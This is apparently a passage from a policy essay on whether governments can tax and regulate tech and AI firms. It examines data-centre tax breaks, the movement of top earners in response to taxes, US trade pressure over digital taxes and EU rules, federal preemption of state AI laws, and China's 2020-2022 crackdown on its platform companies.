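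Wyden would end the same deduction and several other tax breaks, and add a tax on the revenue of data-centre operators. If an operator keeps 10 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, a 3% revenue tax takes 30% of that profit. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden's Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* claims that the total tax on data centres could exceed 100% of profits in some parts of the country. The claim depends on a rate that Wyden hasn't set, and Cato opposes most taxes, but a high enough revenue tax can exceed an operator's profit.

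The Tax Foundation, a research group that favours low and simple taxes, says the Warner and Wyden proposals may drive AI investment overseas because neither covers data centres outside the United States. Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, predicts the same of a tax on computing power. They are right that such taxes encourage investment overseas, since taxing only American data centres makes foreign ones relatively cheaper. The size of the effect is much less certain, because a firm building abroad also has to find power and may need a licence to export the chips.

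The best evidence on the size of tax breaks comes from American states, which have spent heavily to attract data centres. Ohio's exemption cost almost 12 times its forecast in 2026. Texas raised its estimate of the 2025 cost from $130 million to about $1 billion within two years. Virginia, home to the world's largest cluster of data centres, gave up $928 million in tax revenue in the 2023 fiscal year and about $1.6 billion two years later. These costs grow with every new server, and states generally don't cap the total, so forecasts made before the AI boom were bound to be far too low.

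Researchers disagree about how much this spending affected where companies invested. Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption wouldn't have come to the state without it. Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, reviewed studies of business incentives in general in 2018 and concluded that they decide between 2% and 25% of location choices. If a quarter of the exempted data centres came because of the exemption, the state would be subsidising four for each one it attracted.

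Data centres may be unusually sensitive to sales tax because they replace expensive equipment every few years. They also employ few people and can serve customers from a distance, which makes it easier to choose among sites. So the true figure may be well above Bartik's range. But Virginia's 90% estimate is about losing data centres to other states, more than 30 of which offer similar exemptions. A company that turned down Virginia would probably have built in Ohio or Georgia. A federal tax would apply there too, so the estimate doesn't show that such a tax would send the same share abroad.

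Some Virginia counties have raised taxes on data-centre equipment. Prince William County raised its rate on computers from $2.15 to $3.70 per $100 of value, and Henrico County raised its rate from $0.40 to $2.60 in 2025, according to the AI Now Institute's *Tax, Subsidies, and Incentives*. Loudoun County, which has the largest part of the state's data-centre cluster, charges even more, at about $4.15. Firms kept building there because of its fibre-optic cables and the other data centres nearby. This shows that a good location can attract firms despite a high tax, though the taxes may still have had some effect.

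Even some opponents of new taxes think the subsidies are unnecessary. Leddy reports that Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute warned that blocking data centres would send the business overseas, but also predicted that firms would build them without subsidies and said governments should end the subsidies first. In many places, residents would welcome data centres going elsewhere. Voters favoured limits on them in 52 of 53 local ballot measures in 2026, according to Ballotpedia figures cited by Akin.

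### Scientists and other high earners

People can move between states far more easily than data centres can. In *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (2017), the economists Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson used American patents from 1976 to 2010 to track "star" scientists, those in the top 5% by number of patents. They compared the flow of these scientists between each pair of states before and after tax changes.

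When the share of income that scientists could keep after tax rose by 1% in one state relative to another, the yearly flow of scientists towards it rose by about 1.8% in the long run. The corresponding figure for corporate tax was 1.9%, and the effect appeared among scientists at companies but not at universities, as one would expect if firms were moving the jobs.

These percentages apply to the number of scientists who move each year. Suppose 100 star scientists a year move from California to Texas, and California raises its income tax so that they keep 45 cents of each extra dollar instead of 50, a 10% drop. About 118 would then move each year. Losing another 18 top researchers a year matters to a state, and the losses add up, but most of the scientists stay. Moving between states requires no visa, so the results probably overstate how readily researchers would leave the country.

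People can also reduce the revenue from a tax without moving. In 2012 California raised its top income tax rates by up to three percentage points. Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu found that an extra 0.8% of the affected taxpayers left the following year. Departures and lower reported incomes together cost the state about 45% of the revenue it would otherwise have gained, and most of that loss came from people who stayed.

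Billionaires are more mobile than other rich people. Until 2001 a federal credit offset state estate taxes, so they did not change the total tax bill of the very rich. After Congress phased out the credit, the number of the 400 richest Americans living in states with an estate tax fell by 35% relative to other states, according to another study by Moretti and Wilson. They found that the tax still raised more revenue than it lost in most states, because the estates of those who stayed were so large.

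### Proposition 40

California's Proposition 40 tested how far billionaires would go to avoid a large one-time tax. A healthcare workers' union in the state proposed it in late 2025, mainly to replace federal health care funding that Congress had cut. Anyone worth more than about $1 billion would have owed 5% of their wealth, with the option of paying over five years.

The residency date, ten months before the vote, was meant to stop billionaires from waiting for the result and then leaving. Anyone still resident in January could not avoid this tax by moving later. But the proposal was public before the residency date, which gave the richest residents a few weeks to leave, and Rauh and Jaros counted those departures.

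The seven people who left had about $540 billion in total and would have owed $27 billion. Rauh and Jaros estimated that the tax would raise about $70 billion less than the $100 billion its backers projected, so the departures explain less than half of the gap. The rest must come from other assumptions, such as how much those who stayed would have reduced the wealth they reported. California's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst expected the tax to raise tens of billions of dollars, and then to cost the state hundreds of millions a year or more in lost income tax.

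Whether the seven had left is a legal question. Zucman's objection is strong because buying a house in Florida isn't enough to end California residency. Officials look at where a person's family, main home, doctors, clubs and business life are, and at whether the person intends to come back. Someone who left in December but kept an estate in California and worked there in the spring might well still have counted as a resident. If voters had approved the tax, the state would probably have spent years in court over it, with up to $27 billion at stake.

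Many technology founders own a small part of their company but control it through shares with extra votes. Founders and other opponents said that one clause would have valued a founder's stake in a private company by votes instead of ownership. A founder with 10% of the shares and 50% of the votes in a $20 billion company would then have owed $500 million instead of $100 million. Supporters replied that owners could submit an appraisal showing the true value. Either way, founders whose wealth was all in shares they couldn't easily sell had more reason to worry than investors with listed stocks.

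Venture investors don't seem to have lost interest in California while the tax was pending. The San Francisco Bay Area took about 57% of American venture funding in 2024, according to Crunchbase. In the first three months of 2026, after the residency date, Anthropic raised $30 billion and OpenAI about $120 billion, and both kept their headquarters in San Francisco. This is weak evidence about the tax, because two companies dominate the total, most of the investors wouldn't have owed anything themselves, and nobody knew whether the measure would pass. But it does count against the claim that the mere prospect of the tax would drive investment out.

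Billionaires also spent money to defeat the measure. Sergey Brin gave $20 million early in 2026 to a new group, Building a Better California, and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, gave $3 million to a business association that opposed the tax. Brin's fortune was then about $240 billion, so he would have owed about $12 billion, 600 times what he gave. This political spending, a form of what Hirschman called voice, was far cheaper than paying the tax or leaving, and Brin could still move. After the measure's defeat in November, the state will never test the residency claims or the revenue estimates.

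### Why a founder's move differs from a firm's

A founder can escape a state tax on personal wealth by buying a house in another state and accepting some inconvenience. Moving could have saved Brin up to $12 billion, far more than the move would have cost. If a firm left California to save its founder that money, the firm would have to pay for its own move, and its other shareholders would gain nothing.

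When only the founder leaves, the state loses his income tax, which may be substantial, and any wealth tax it hoped to collect, but it keeps its authority over the company. The seven departures are therefore good evidence that a single state will struggle to tax billionaires' wealth, but almost no evidence about whether OpenAI or Google would move to avoid a safety law.

A personal move by an executive can still lead the company to move work over time. An executive who settles in Miami may want an office there, then a larger one. This link is probably strongest at companies whose founders control the votes and whose staff already work in several cities.

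Founders could easily avoid a Californian wealth tax by moving to Florida, but a federal one would be much harder to escape. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so moving to Monaco wouldn't end the obligation. A billionaire who gives up citizenship generally owes tax on the gains in his shares as if he had sold them the day before.

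## Pressure from the firms' home government

No large platform left Britain or France over their digital revenue taxes. Canada passed a similar tax but dropped it in June 2025, before collecting any money, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it.

Retaliation by a firm's home government can be a stronger threat than the firm's exit. If Google left Canada over a tax, Canadians would lose its products and Google would lose its Canadian profits. If the US government instead put a tariff on Canadian steel, Canadian steelworkers would suffer for a tax on a different industry, and Google would keep its Canadian customers. American steel buyers would bear part of the cost, but Google wouldn't, so the president's threat can be credible even when Google's threat to leave would be a bluff. The president's threat can also be much larger, since a firm can withdraw only its own business,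 while a government can put tariffs on anything the host country sells to it.

Firms hardly need to speak in public when the US government objects on their behalf. When the EU fined Google in July 2026 and Trump threatened tariffs in response, Google said that it had raised its concerns and appreciated the administration's engagement, according to Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*. The White House wrote in a 2025 fact sheet that "only America should be allowed to tax American firms", quoted in Western Standard's *Petition calls on Carney government to restore $3.7 billion Google tax* (2026).

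### Tariffs, investor taxes and visa bans

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's chief trade official, act against foreign practices that are unreasonable or discriminatory and burden American commerce. USTR opens an investigation, asks the other government for consultations and holds a hearing. If it finds against the practice, it proposes tariffs or other restrictions and imposes them after taking public comments.

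USTR opened a case against Brazil on 15 July 2025, ruled against it on 1 June 2026 and then announced a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods (USTR, 2026). The complaints included Brazil's treatment of American technology companies. Jamieson Greer, the Trade Representative, said Brazil had punished them for refusing to censor political speech. The complaints also covered ethanol, deforestation and three other subjects, so Brazil probably couldn't have ended the case by changing its platform rules alone.

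The year this took gives host states more time to bargain, or to wait for an American election. Until February 2026, Trump used the emergency powers act to announce tariffs within days. The Supreme Court then ruled that the act doesn't authorise tariffs, which left him with slower laws. Axios' *Trump escalates EU tech fight with new tariff threat* (2026) describes Section 301 as his new, "more bureaucratic" route. Two small businesses have already sued, arguing that the administration is misusing Section 301 to replace the tariffs it lost.

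Section 899 would have punished investors instead of exporters. The House of Representatives passed it in May 2025 as part of a large tax bill. It would have raised American taxes on people and companies from countries with taxes that Congress considered unfair, including digital services taxes and parts of the global minimum tax. The increase would have started at five percentage points and grown by five each year, up to 20 points above the normal legal rate. A French investor who paid 15% on American dividends under a tax treaty would have paid 20% in the first year and 25% in the second. Foreign investors might have sold American shares in response, so carrying out the threat could also have been expensive for the United States.

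Visa bans do the United States almost no harm. In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would refuse visas to foreigners it held responsible for censoring Americans. That December it barred Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had told OpenAI that Europe's AI rules were not negotiable, and four leaders of groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. A visa ban hurts an individual rather than their country's economy, so it is unlikely to change a law by itself. It could still make officials more cautious about signing a fine, particularly if they hope to work in the United States later.

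### Canada's digital services tax

Canada's tax became law in June 2024. It took 3% of large technology firms' revenue from Canadian users, starting with revenue from 2022, so the first bill covered three years. American industry groups estimated that bill at about US$2 billion. Parliament's budget office had estimated in 2023 that the tax would raise C$7.2 billion over five years.

The Biden administration had also objected to the tax and began a formal dispute in August 2024, but it imposed no tariffs. The dispute became urgent in 2025 because Canada was also trying to get Trump to lift new tariffs on its steel, aluminium and cars. At the G7 summit in Alberta in mid-June, Trump and Prime Minister Mark Carney agreed to aim for a deal within 30 days.

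On Friday 27 June, three days before the first payment was due, Trump ended all trade talks because of the tax and said he would tell Canada within a week what tariff it would pay. On Sunday evening, the Canadian cabinet announced that it would not collect the tax, and the talks resumed. Carney told reporters that it made no sense to collect the money and then hand it back.

Canada's decision to drop the tax was easy to defend at the time. The tax would have raised about C$1.4 billion a year, and Canada sells the United States more than C$500 billion of goods a year. A 5% tariff on those goods would come to C$25 billion. If Canadians bore half of that, dropping the tax was worthwhile as long as it cut the chance of such a tariff by more than about 11 percentage points.

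Canada got very little for dropping the tax. A month later Trump raised the tariff on Canadian goods not covered by the two countries' trade agreement from 25% to 35%. In October 2025 he froze the talks again over an Ontario-funded advertisement that quoted Ronald Reagan criticising tariffs. Greer said in July 2026 that he was glad the tax had gone but that countries "don't really get credit for doing something bad and then undoing it", according to CityNews' *Canada's concessions have meant little to Trump administration* (2026). The tariffs might have been higher if Canada had kept the tax.

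Canada made another concession in June 2026, when it said it would drop the payments that streaming services had to make towards Canadian programmes. Karadeglija (2026), in *Carney says he won't backtrack on digital services tax, streamers' CanCon payments*, reports that American negotiators still objected to Canada's streaming law, and that Carney gave this as one reason for ending the talks in August. One would expect the United States to bargain this way if it had learned that Canada gives in.

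Canada then announced counter-tariffs of 15% to 50% on hundreds of American products. Two days later its trade minister, Dominic LeBlanc, said the United States was withdrawing its demands on French labelling and the promotion of Canadian content, according to Global News' *U.S. ‘withdrawing’ demands on Canadian content, bilingual labelling*. Trump denied ever making the demands. Resistance may have worked better than concession, or there may have been a misunderstanding that both sides found useful. Carney has ruled out bringing the digital tax back.

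### Countries that kept their taxes

| Country | Digital tax at the start of 2025 | Share of goods exports that went to the US in 2024 | What it did in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 3%, not yet collected | About 76% | Dropped it |
| India | 6% on online advertising | About 20% | Dropped it |
| Britain | 2% | About 16% | Kept it |
| Italy | 3% | About 10% | Kept it |
| France | 3% | About 8% | Kept it |

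Canada depends more on the American market than the other countries do, but dependence doesn't explain India, which sent only a slightly larger share of its exports to the United States than Britain did. India dropped its tax in April 2025 while seeking a trade agreement, whereas Britain signed a trade deal in May that did not remove its tax. Britain offered other things that Trump wanted, including better access for American beef and ethanol. A president can drop a technology firm's complaint in exchange for something he values more, which a firm bargaining for itself would not do.

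The European taxes had also survived earlier US tariff threats. USTR found against France's tax under Section 301 in 2019, then announced a 25% tariff on $1.3 billion of French goods such as handbags and cosmetics, but suspended it before it took effect. It did much the same to Britain, Italy, Spain and others in 2021. That October the United States agreed to withdraw the tariffs and let these countries keep their taxes until a global agreement on taxing large companies replaced them, which hasn't happened. France and Italy also have the EU behind them, because the European Commission negotiates trade for all EU members.

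A tax that already raises money is harder to abandon than one that has raised nothing, because the treasury has to replace the revenue. This makes new taxes the natural target. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on goods from EU countries that were planning digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. A country that wants to tax AI companies' revenue would start in Canada's position, with a tax that has not yet raised money, rather than in France's.

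### The minimum-tax exemption for American groups

Section 899 never became law, but proposing it won the United States a concession from the other G7 countries. On 26 June 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an understanding with them and asked Congress to remove the provision from the tax bill. Two days later the G7, which Canada was chairing that year, published the terms. Groups with American parent companies would be exempt from the top-up taxes that other countries charge, under the global minimum tax, on profits reported elsewhere. The exemption was one of two tax concessions Canada made that weekend.

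If a low-tax country charges no top-up tax of its own, an American company's profits there are now subject only to the American tax on foreign earnings. That tax generally pools a company's foreign profits, so high taxes in one country can offset low taxes in another.

The G7 couldn't change the minimum tax by itself, but the other participating countries accepted the exemption in January 2026, and it applies to profits from the start of that year. They also agreed to review by 2029 whether the exemption was distorting competition. The G7 statement left digital services taxes for later talks.

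The threat behind the deal has since weakened. Two senior Republicans, Senator Mike Crapo and Representative Jason Smith, said in June 2025 that Congress would act at once if other countries backed out, but their party will not control either chamber from January 2027. Even so, a government that withdrew the exemption now would have to reopen its own tax law and risk a tariff, and its companies would gain little.

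In the G7 case, the other countries' concession got them what they had bargained for, the removal of the investor tax from the bill. Canada, by contrast, gave up its tax in return for resumed talks, which the United States could break off again at any time.

### The EU's digital rules

The EU has made concessions on tariffs but has mostly kept its rules for platforms. The main ones are the Digital Markets Act, on competition, and the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to deal with illegal content and other risks. Trump first threatened a Section 301 case over European digital policy in September 2025, after the Commission fined Google $3.5 billion (Fortnam 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). In December, the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named possible targets, including the French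 AI developer Mistral. A dispute about American platforms could therefore hurt Europe's own frontier AI firm.

The threat returned on 24 July 2026, the day after the Commission fined Google about $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act. Trump promised an immediate investigation, a substantial tariff and the full reversal of the penalties. He claimed that the EU had fined American companies without explanation, which DW pointed out was false. Members of Congress had urged him to open a case days before (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). The European Parliament had approved the EU's side of its trade deal with the United States only a month earlier, so keeping that bargain had not protected the EU from new threats (Argus Media, 2026, *US levels new tariff threat against EU*).

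The Commission responded with what Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, called a strategy of buying time through dialogue, according to Zougla's *Ο Τραμπ συνεχίζει να κλιμακώνει τις εμπορικές του απειλές*, a Greek reprint of a Politico article. Officials kept talks about digital rules at a technical level. They thought that the Supreme Court's ruling and the approaching midterm elections had made Trump less dangerous.

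So far they have been right. In August a USTR official expected the investigation to open soon, but in late November Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), a conservative opinion article, was still urging Trump to open it. It argued, correctly, that he needed no votes in Congress to do so. It also quoted France's Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, calling a Google fine of roughly $5 billion "a new revenue stream". Remarks like that make it harder for the EU to argue that its fines are only about competition.

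The United States could also put pressure on the EU through a separate Section 301 case about excess manufacturing capacity, in which USTR proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods on 25 November. That rate matches the ceiling in the 2025 trade deal, but USTR also proposed 20% if it finds the EU's commitments or the consultations unsatisfactory, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). In the deal, the EU promised not to let telecoms companies charge platforms for carrying their traffic, but Townhall reports that a parliamentary committee is considering changes that could allow such fees. If the EU adopted them, USTR could call that a broken commitment and raise the tariff without a new investigation. The Commission expects the 15% ceiling to hold, according to Frankl's *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück* (2026).

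### Why the EU postponed its high-risk AI duties

The EU has loosened the AI Act. Duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed most of them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

American pressure may well have contributed to the European Commission's proposal in November 2025 to pause the EU's AI Act. Vice President JD Vance attacked European AI regulation at a summit in Paris that February, and in April the US government wrote to the Commission to oppose its draft code of practice for general-purpose models. In July a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause in the act. The November proposal followed months of tariff threats.

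The heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for the same thing more specifically in July 2025, when they called for a two-year pause. Sweden's prime minister had also asked for a delay. In September Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report on competitiveness shaped the Commission's programme, said that the EU should hold back the high-risk rules until it understood their drawbacks.

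The rules also weren't ready. A company can show that it complies with the act by following technical standards, but European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for finishing them. The Commission then missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high risk. Without either, a hospital or a software supplier would have had to guess what the law required. Some countries hadn't yet appointed the authorities meant to enforce it.

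The rules the EU chose to postpone are better evidence of its reasons than the timing is, and they suggest that the Commission's main aim was not to satisfy the US government. The postponed high-risk duties fall largely on employers, banks and manufacturers, many of them European. The act's duties on general-purpose models, which bind OpenAI and Google and were the subject of the American letter, began on schedule in August 2025. The EU also didn't weaken the Digital Markets Act or the Digital Services Act in the same package, although Trump complained about those far more.

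Unfinished standards probably made some delay unavoidable, and European lobbying probably helped make it long. American pressure may have led the Commission to change its mind sooner, but the postponement can probably be explained without that pressure.

### The federal government and the states

The federal government pressures American states over their AI laws, but it can't put tariffs on them. Its strongest tool is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. That normally takes an act of Congress or a federal rule that Congress has authorised.

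Congress has repeatedly declined to block states from enforcing their AI laws. The House voted in 2025 for a ten-year ban on enforcement, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. Republicans tried again that autumn (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) but failed. In June 2026, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed preempting state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

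Trump's executive order of December 2025 bypassed Congress. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). He is right that an order can't repeal a statute, which is why this one relies on lawsuits and funding restrictions. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC says the agency lacks that power too.

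The pressure has worked in some states. Colorado rewrote its law before any court had ruled on whether it was constitutional. In Utah, a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, proposed duties much like those in California's SB 53. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so the dispute doesn't seem to have turned his voters against him.

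This pressure worked much less well where Democrats were in charge. California legislators scoffed at the threat to withhold money, Bloomberg Law reported. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The White House has more influence over legislators who need the votes of the president's supporters.

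The November 2026 midterms made Congress much less likely to preempt state AI laws. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The change is already visible in the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. Their bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers of the largest models in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead let a state law stand if it protected people more than the federal one. Obernolte hasn't agreed to this revision.

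Democrats can't pass their own version alone, because they lack the 60 Senate votes that most bills need and the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) therefore predicts that state laws will keep setting the standard that companies have to meet. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) notes that the election also left the president's own tools in place, including the litigation task force and the government's rules for buying AI. A court victory for the task force would help the firms more than anything Congress is likely to pass before 2029.

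The industry still uses the threat of exit as it campaigns for a federal law. At a panel on 1 December, the trade group's president, Matt Schruers, warned that smaller companies might withdraw services from states where compliance became too hard (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Frontier AI firms have less reason to leave a state than these smaller companies do. Fiefia, on the same panel, said he would reintroduce his bill in the coming session.

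## China's controls on its platform companies

People who think governments can control large technology firms often point to China. Between late 2020 and 2022, its government stopped what would have been the world's largest share sale, fined several of its most valuable companies and barred most private tutoring businesses from making a profit. The main targets were platform companies, which run the marketplaces, payment apps, games and ride-hailing services that hundreds of millions of Chinese people use, but none of the large ones left the country.

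The campaign is good evidence that a home state can impose heavy losses on very large firms without driving them away. It is much less clear whether the firms' conduct improved enough to justify those losses. The campaign is a poor guide to how newer AI companies would respond, because some have found leaving China much easier than Alibaba would have.

### The campaign from 2020 to 2022

Jack Ma, who founded the online retailer Alibaba, also controlled Ant Group, whose Alipay app handles payments and small loans. In a speech on 24 October 2020, he accused Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops and regulators of stifling innovation. Ant was about to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong and raise at least $34 billion. On 2 November regulators summoned Ma and published draft rules that would require online lenders to provide at least 30% of the money for loans they made jointly with banks.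 Ant provided about 2%. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day, two days before trading was due to start.

The rule had a sensible purpose, because a lender that earns fees on loans but bears almost none of the losses has a reason to lend carelessly. But regulators could have published it months earlier, and many investors concluded that the regulators were punishing Ma for the speech. Ant later had to reorganise under the central bank's supervision, and Ma gave up control of the company in January 2023.

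On 10 April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for making merchants choose between its marketplaces and its rivals'. The fine was 4% of Alibaba's 2019 sales in China, and the law allowed up to 10%. Six months later the regulator fined Meituan, a food delivery company, 3.4 billion yuan for similar conduct and told it to return 1.29 billion yuan in deposits to merchants.

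Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed in New York on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, opened a security review and stopped Didi from registering new users. On 4 July it ordered app stores to remove the app. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, and a month later the regulator fined it 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, for collecting personal data illegally. New users could register again from January 2023.

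The tutoring rules of July 2021 were the harshest. Companies that taught school subjects had to become nonprofits, could no longer raise money on stock markets or from foreigners, and could not teach at weekends or in school holidays. The government said it wanted to reduce children's excessive workload and parents' spending. At the end of August, regulators limited under-18s to playing online games from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. They also approved no new games from late July until the following April, which probably hurt publishers more than the time limit did, since children brought in little revenue.

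The government also bought small stakes that carry special rights. In April 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors, far more influence than a 1% stake normally gives. A state fund took a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in January 2023. These "golden shares" are mostly in companies that publish news and video, so their main purpose is probably control over content. The ByteDance stake was in the company that runs its Chinese apps, not in TikTok.

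### What the campaign cost

The Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks large technology companies listed in Hong Kong, fell by about three-quarters between February 2021 and October 2022. The campaign can't have caused all of that, because in the same period China's property market slumped, the government locked down whole cities to control COVID-19, and rising American interest rates hurt technology shares everywhere. The CSI 300, an index of the largest companies listed in mainland China, fell by about 40%. It includes few platform companies but was fully exposed to the property slump and the lockdowns, so the difference gives a rough idea of how much worse technology companies did, though Hong Kong prices also depend more on foreign investors.

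Share prices on the days of announcements are better evidence. The tutoring company TAL lost 71% of its value on 23 July 2021, when news of the rules leaked, and its rival New Oriental lost 54%. This was two months before the debt crisis at the property developer Evergrande became acute, and well before the 2022 lockdown of Shanghai. Alibaba's New York shares, by contrast, rose about 9% on the first trading day after it was fined. The fine was about 0.5% of the company's market value, and investors had feared something worse. Uncertainty about what regulators would do next seems to have cost Alibaba's shareholders far more than the fine did.

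*Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship*, by Ke Rong, Daniel Sokol, Di Zhou and Feng Zhu, estimates how the antitrust guidelines for platforms that China issued in February 2021 affected start-ups. It compares industries close to the platforms' business with others, before and after the guidelines. New start-ups and venture investment fell in the platform-related industries relative to the rest, the opposite of what antitrust rules are meant to achieve. The comparison removes much of the influence of the pandemic and the property slump, which affected both groups, but it doesn't remove the effect of the government encouraging investment in chips and other industrial technology at the time. If money moved from shopping apps to chipmakers, the gap between the groups would overstate the loss to the whole economy.

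A more famous figure is much less reliable. In 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that the number of start-ups founded in China each year had fallen from about 51,000 in 2018 to about 1,200 in 2023. The data came from IT Juzi, a commercial database that often adds a company only after it raises money, so its counts for recent years are too low. Its figures also began falling before regulators stopped Ant's listing.

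Job losses were clearest in tutoring, where New Oriental alone dismissed 60,000 people. Alibaba and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, also cut thousands of jobs in 2022, but so did large American technology companies. Consumer spending in China was also weak, so it is hard to say how many of the cuts at Alibaba and Tencent the campaign caused.

### What merchants, workers and children gained

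Merchants clearly benefited, because Meituan had to return their deposits and Alibaba had to stop punishing sellers who also opened shops on rival sites. Alibaba lost market share in the years after its fine, though its rivals Pinduoduo and Douyin were already growing quickly before then.

Delivery riders gained less. In July 2021 seven government agencies told platforms to ensure riders earned at least the local minimum wage and to stop using the strictest delivery deadlines their software could calculate. These were guidelines, and most riders still had no employment contract years later. A trial scheme that began in seven provinces and cities in July 2022 did require platforms to pay for work-injury insurance, and it covered several million riders and drivers within two years. Some riders got wider social insurance only in 2025, when JD.com entered food delivery and began competing with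 Meituan for staff.

Tencent reported that children accounted for 0.7% of the time people spent on its Chinese games in September 2021, down from 6.4% a year earlier. That counts only accounts registered to children, and children could play on a parent's account. David Zendle and colleagues tested a looser limit from 2019, using seven billion hours of playing records, and found no credible sign that heavy gaming had fallen. Their data couldn't separate children from adults, and the 2021 limit was stricter, so it may have worked better. Still, their study is a reason not to treat Tencent's compliance figures as proof that children play less.

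### Why enforcement swings

Angela Huyue Zhang's *High Wire* (2024) tries to explain why China's government tolerated its platform companies for years and then cracked down on them all at once. Zhang attributes this to the hierarchy of the Chinese state. The top leaders decide policy but depend for information on lower officials, who have strong reasons to follow the leaders' mood.

While the leadership praised internet companies, an agency that attacked them risked its position, so agencies did little and problems accumulated. In December 2020 the leadership announced that it would prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital". Agencies competed to show zeal, each using its own powers with little coordination. The Didi review and the tutoring rules came from different bodies within the same month. Officials were also reluctant to report that enforcement had gone too far, so the leadership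 learned this late, largely from falling share prices. It then reversed course, and agencies became lenient again. Zhang concludes that the system can act very quickly but tends to overshoot in both directions, and that private investors lose confidence as a result.

*The Great Rectification*, by Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, describes the campaign as a lasting change in how China governs platforms that brought together concerns about finance, competition, data and workers that had been building for years. The timing of two data laws partly supports this view. China published a draft data security law in July 2020 and the first draft of its personal data law on 21 October, three days before Ma's speech. The speech may have affected when and how harshly regulators treated Ant, but it can't have prompted the two laws, which officials had already drafted.

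The political scientists Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai put more weight on politics. They describe "party-state capitalism", in which the Communist Party increasingly puts its own security ahead of growth and extends its control inside private firms. The golden shares fit this account better than one based on consumer protection.

Creemers's and Zhang's accounts are partly compatible. The data laws remained in force after the campaign, as Creemers would expect, while enforcement became much milder, as Zhang would expect. They differ more on the future. If Zhang is right, firms should expect another abrupt shift whenever the leaders' priorities change, however detailed the laws have become.

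The easing began in March 2022, when Vice Premier Liu He promised, after a sharp fall in share prices, that the government would finish its work on the platforms as soon as possible. In January 2023 a senior central bank official said that work on the financial businesses of 14 platform companies was largely complete. Regulators fined Ant 7.1 billion yuan that July, and days later Premier Li Qiang met platform executives to encourage them to invest.

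The reversal had a setback in December 2023, when the games regulator published draft limits on spending in online games and Tencent and NetEase lost about $80 billion in market value in a day. The regulator soon withdrew the draft, and the official responsible lost his post. On 17 February 2025 President Xi Jinping met business leaders in Beijing and told them the private sector had great prospects. The audience included Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, whose AI model had drawn worldwide attention a month earlier. A law to promote the private economy followed in April. By then the government needed these companies to revive a weak economy and to compete in AI.

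### Why the large platforms stayed

Alibaba, Meituan and Didi earned most of their revenue from people in China, so leaving the market would have meant giving it up. Moving only their headquarters would have gained them almost nothing, because the rules on merchants, drivers and children applied to any company serving the Chinese market, wherever it was based.

Licensing strengthened platforms' ties to China. An internet company there needs a licence that generally goes only to firms under Chinese control. Many platforms therefore have a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which sells shares to foreign investors and has contracts entitling it to the profits of a licensed Chinese company. Chinese regulators can hurt those investors without reaching the Cayman company. Didi's New York shareholders owned part of a Cayman firm, and they lost heavily after the Cyberspace Administration ordered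 Chinese app stores to remove its app.

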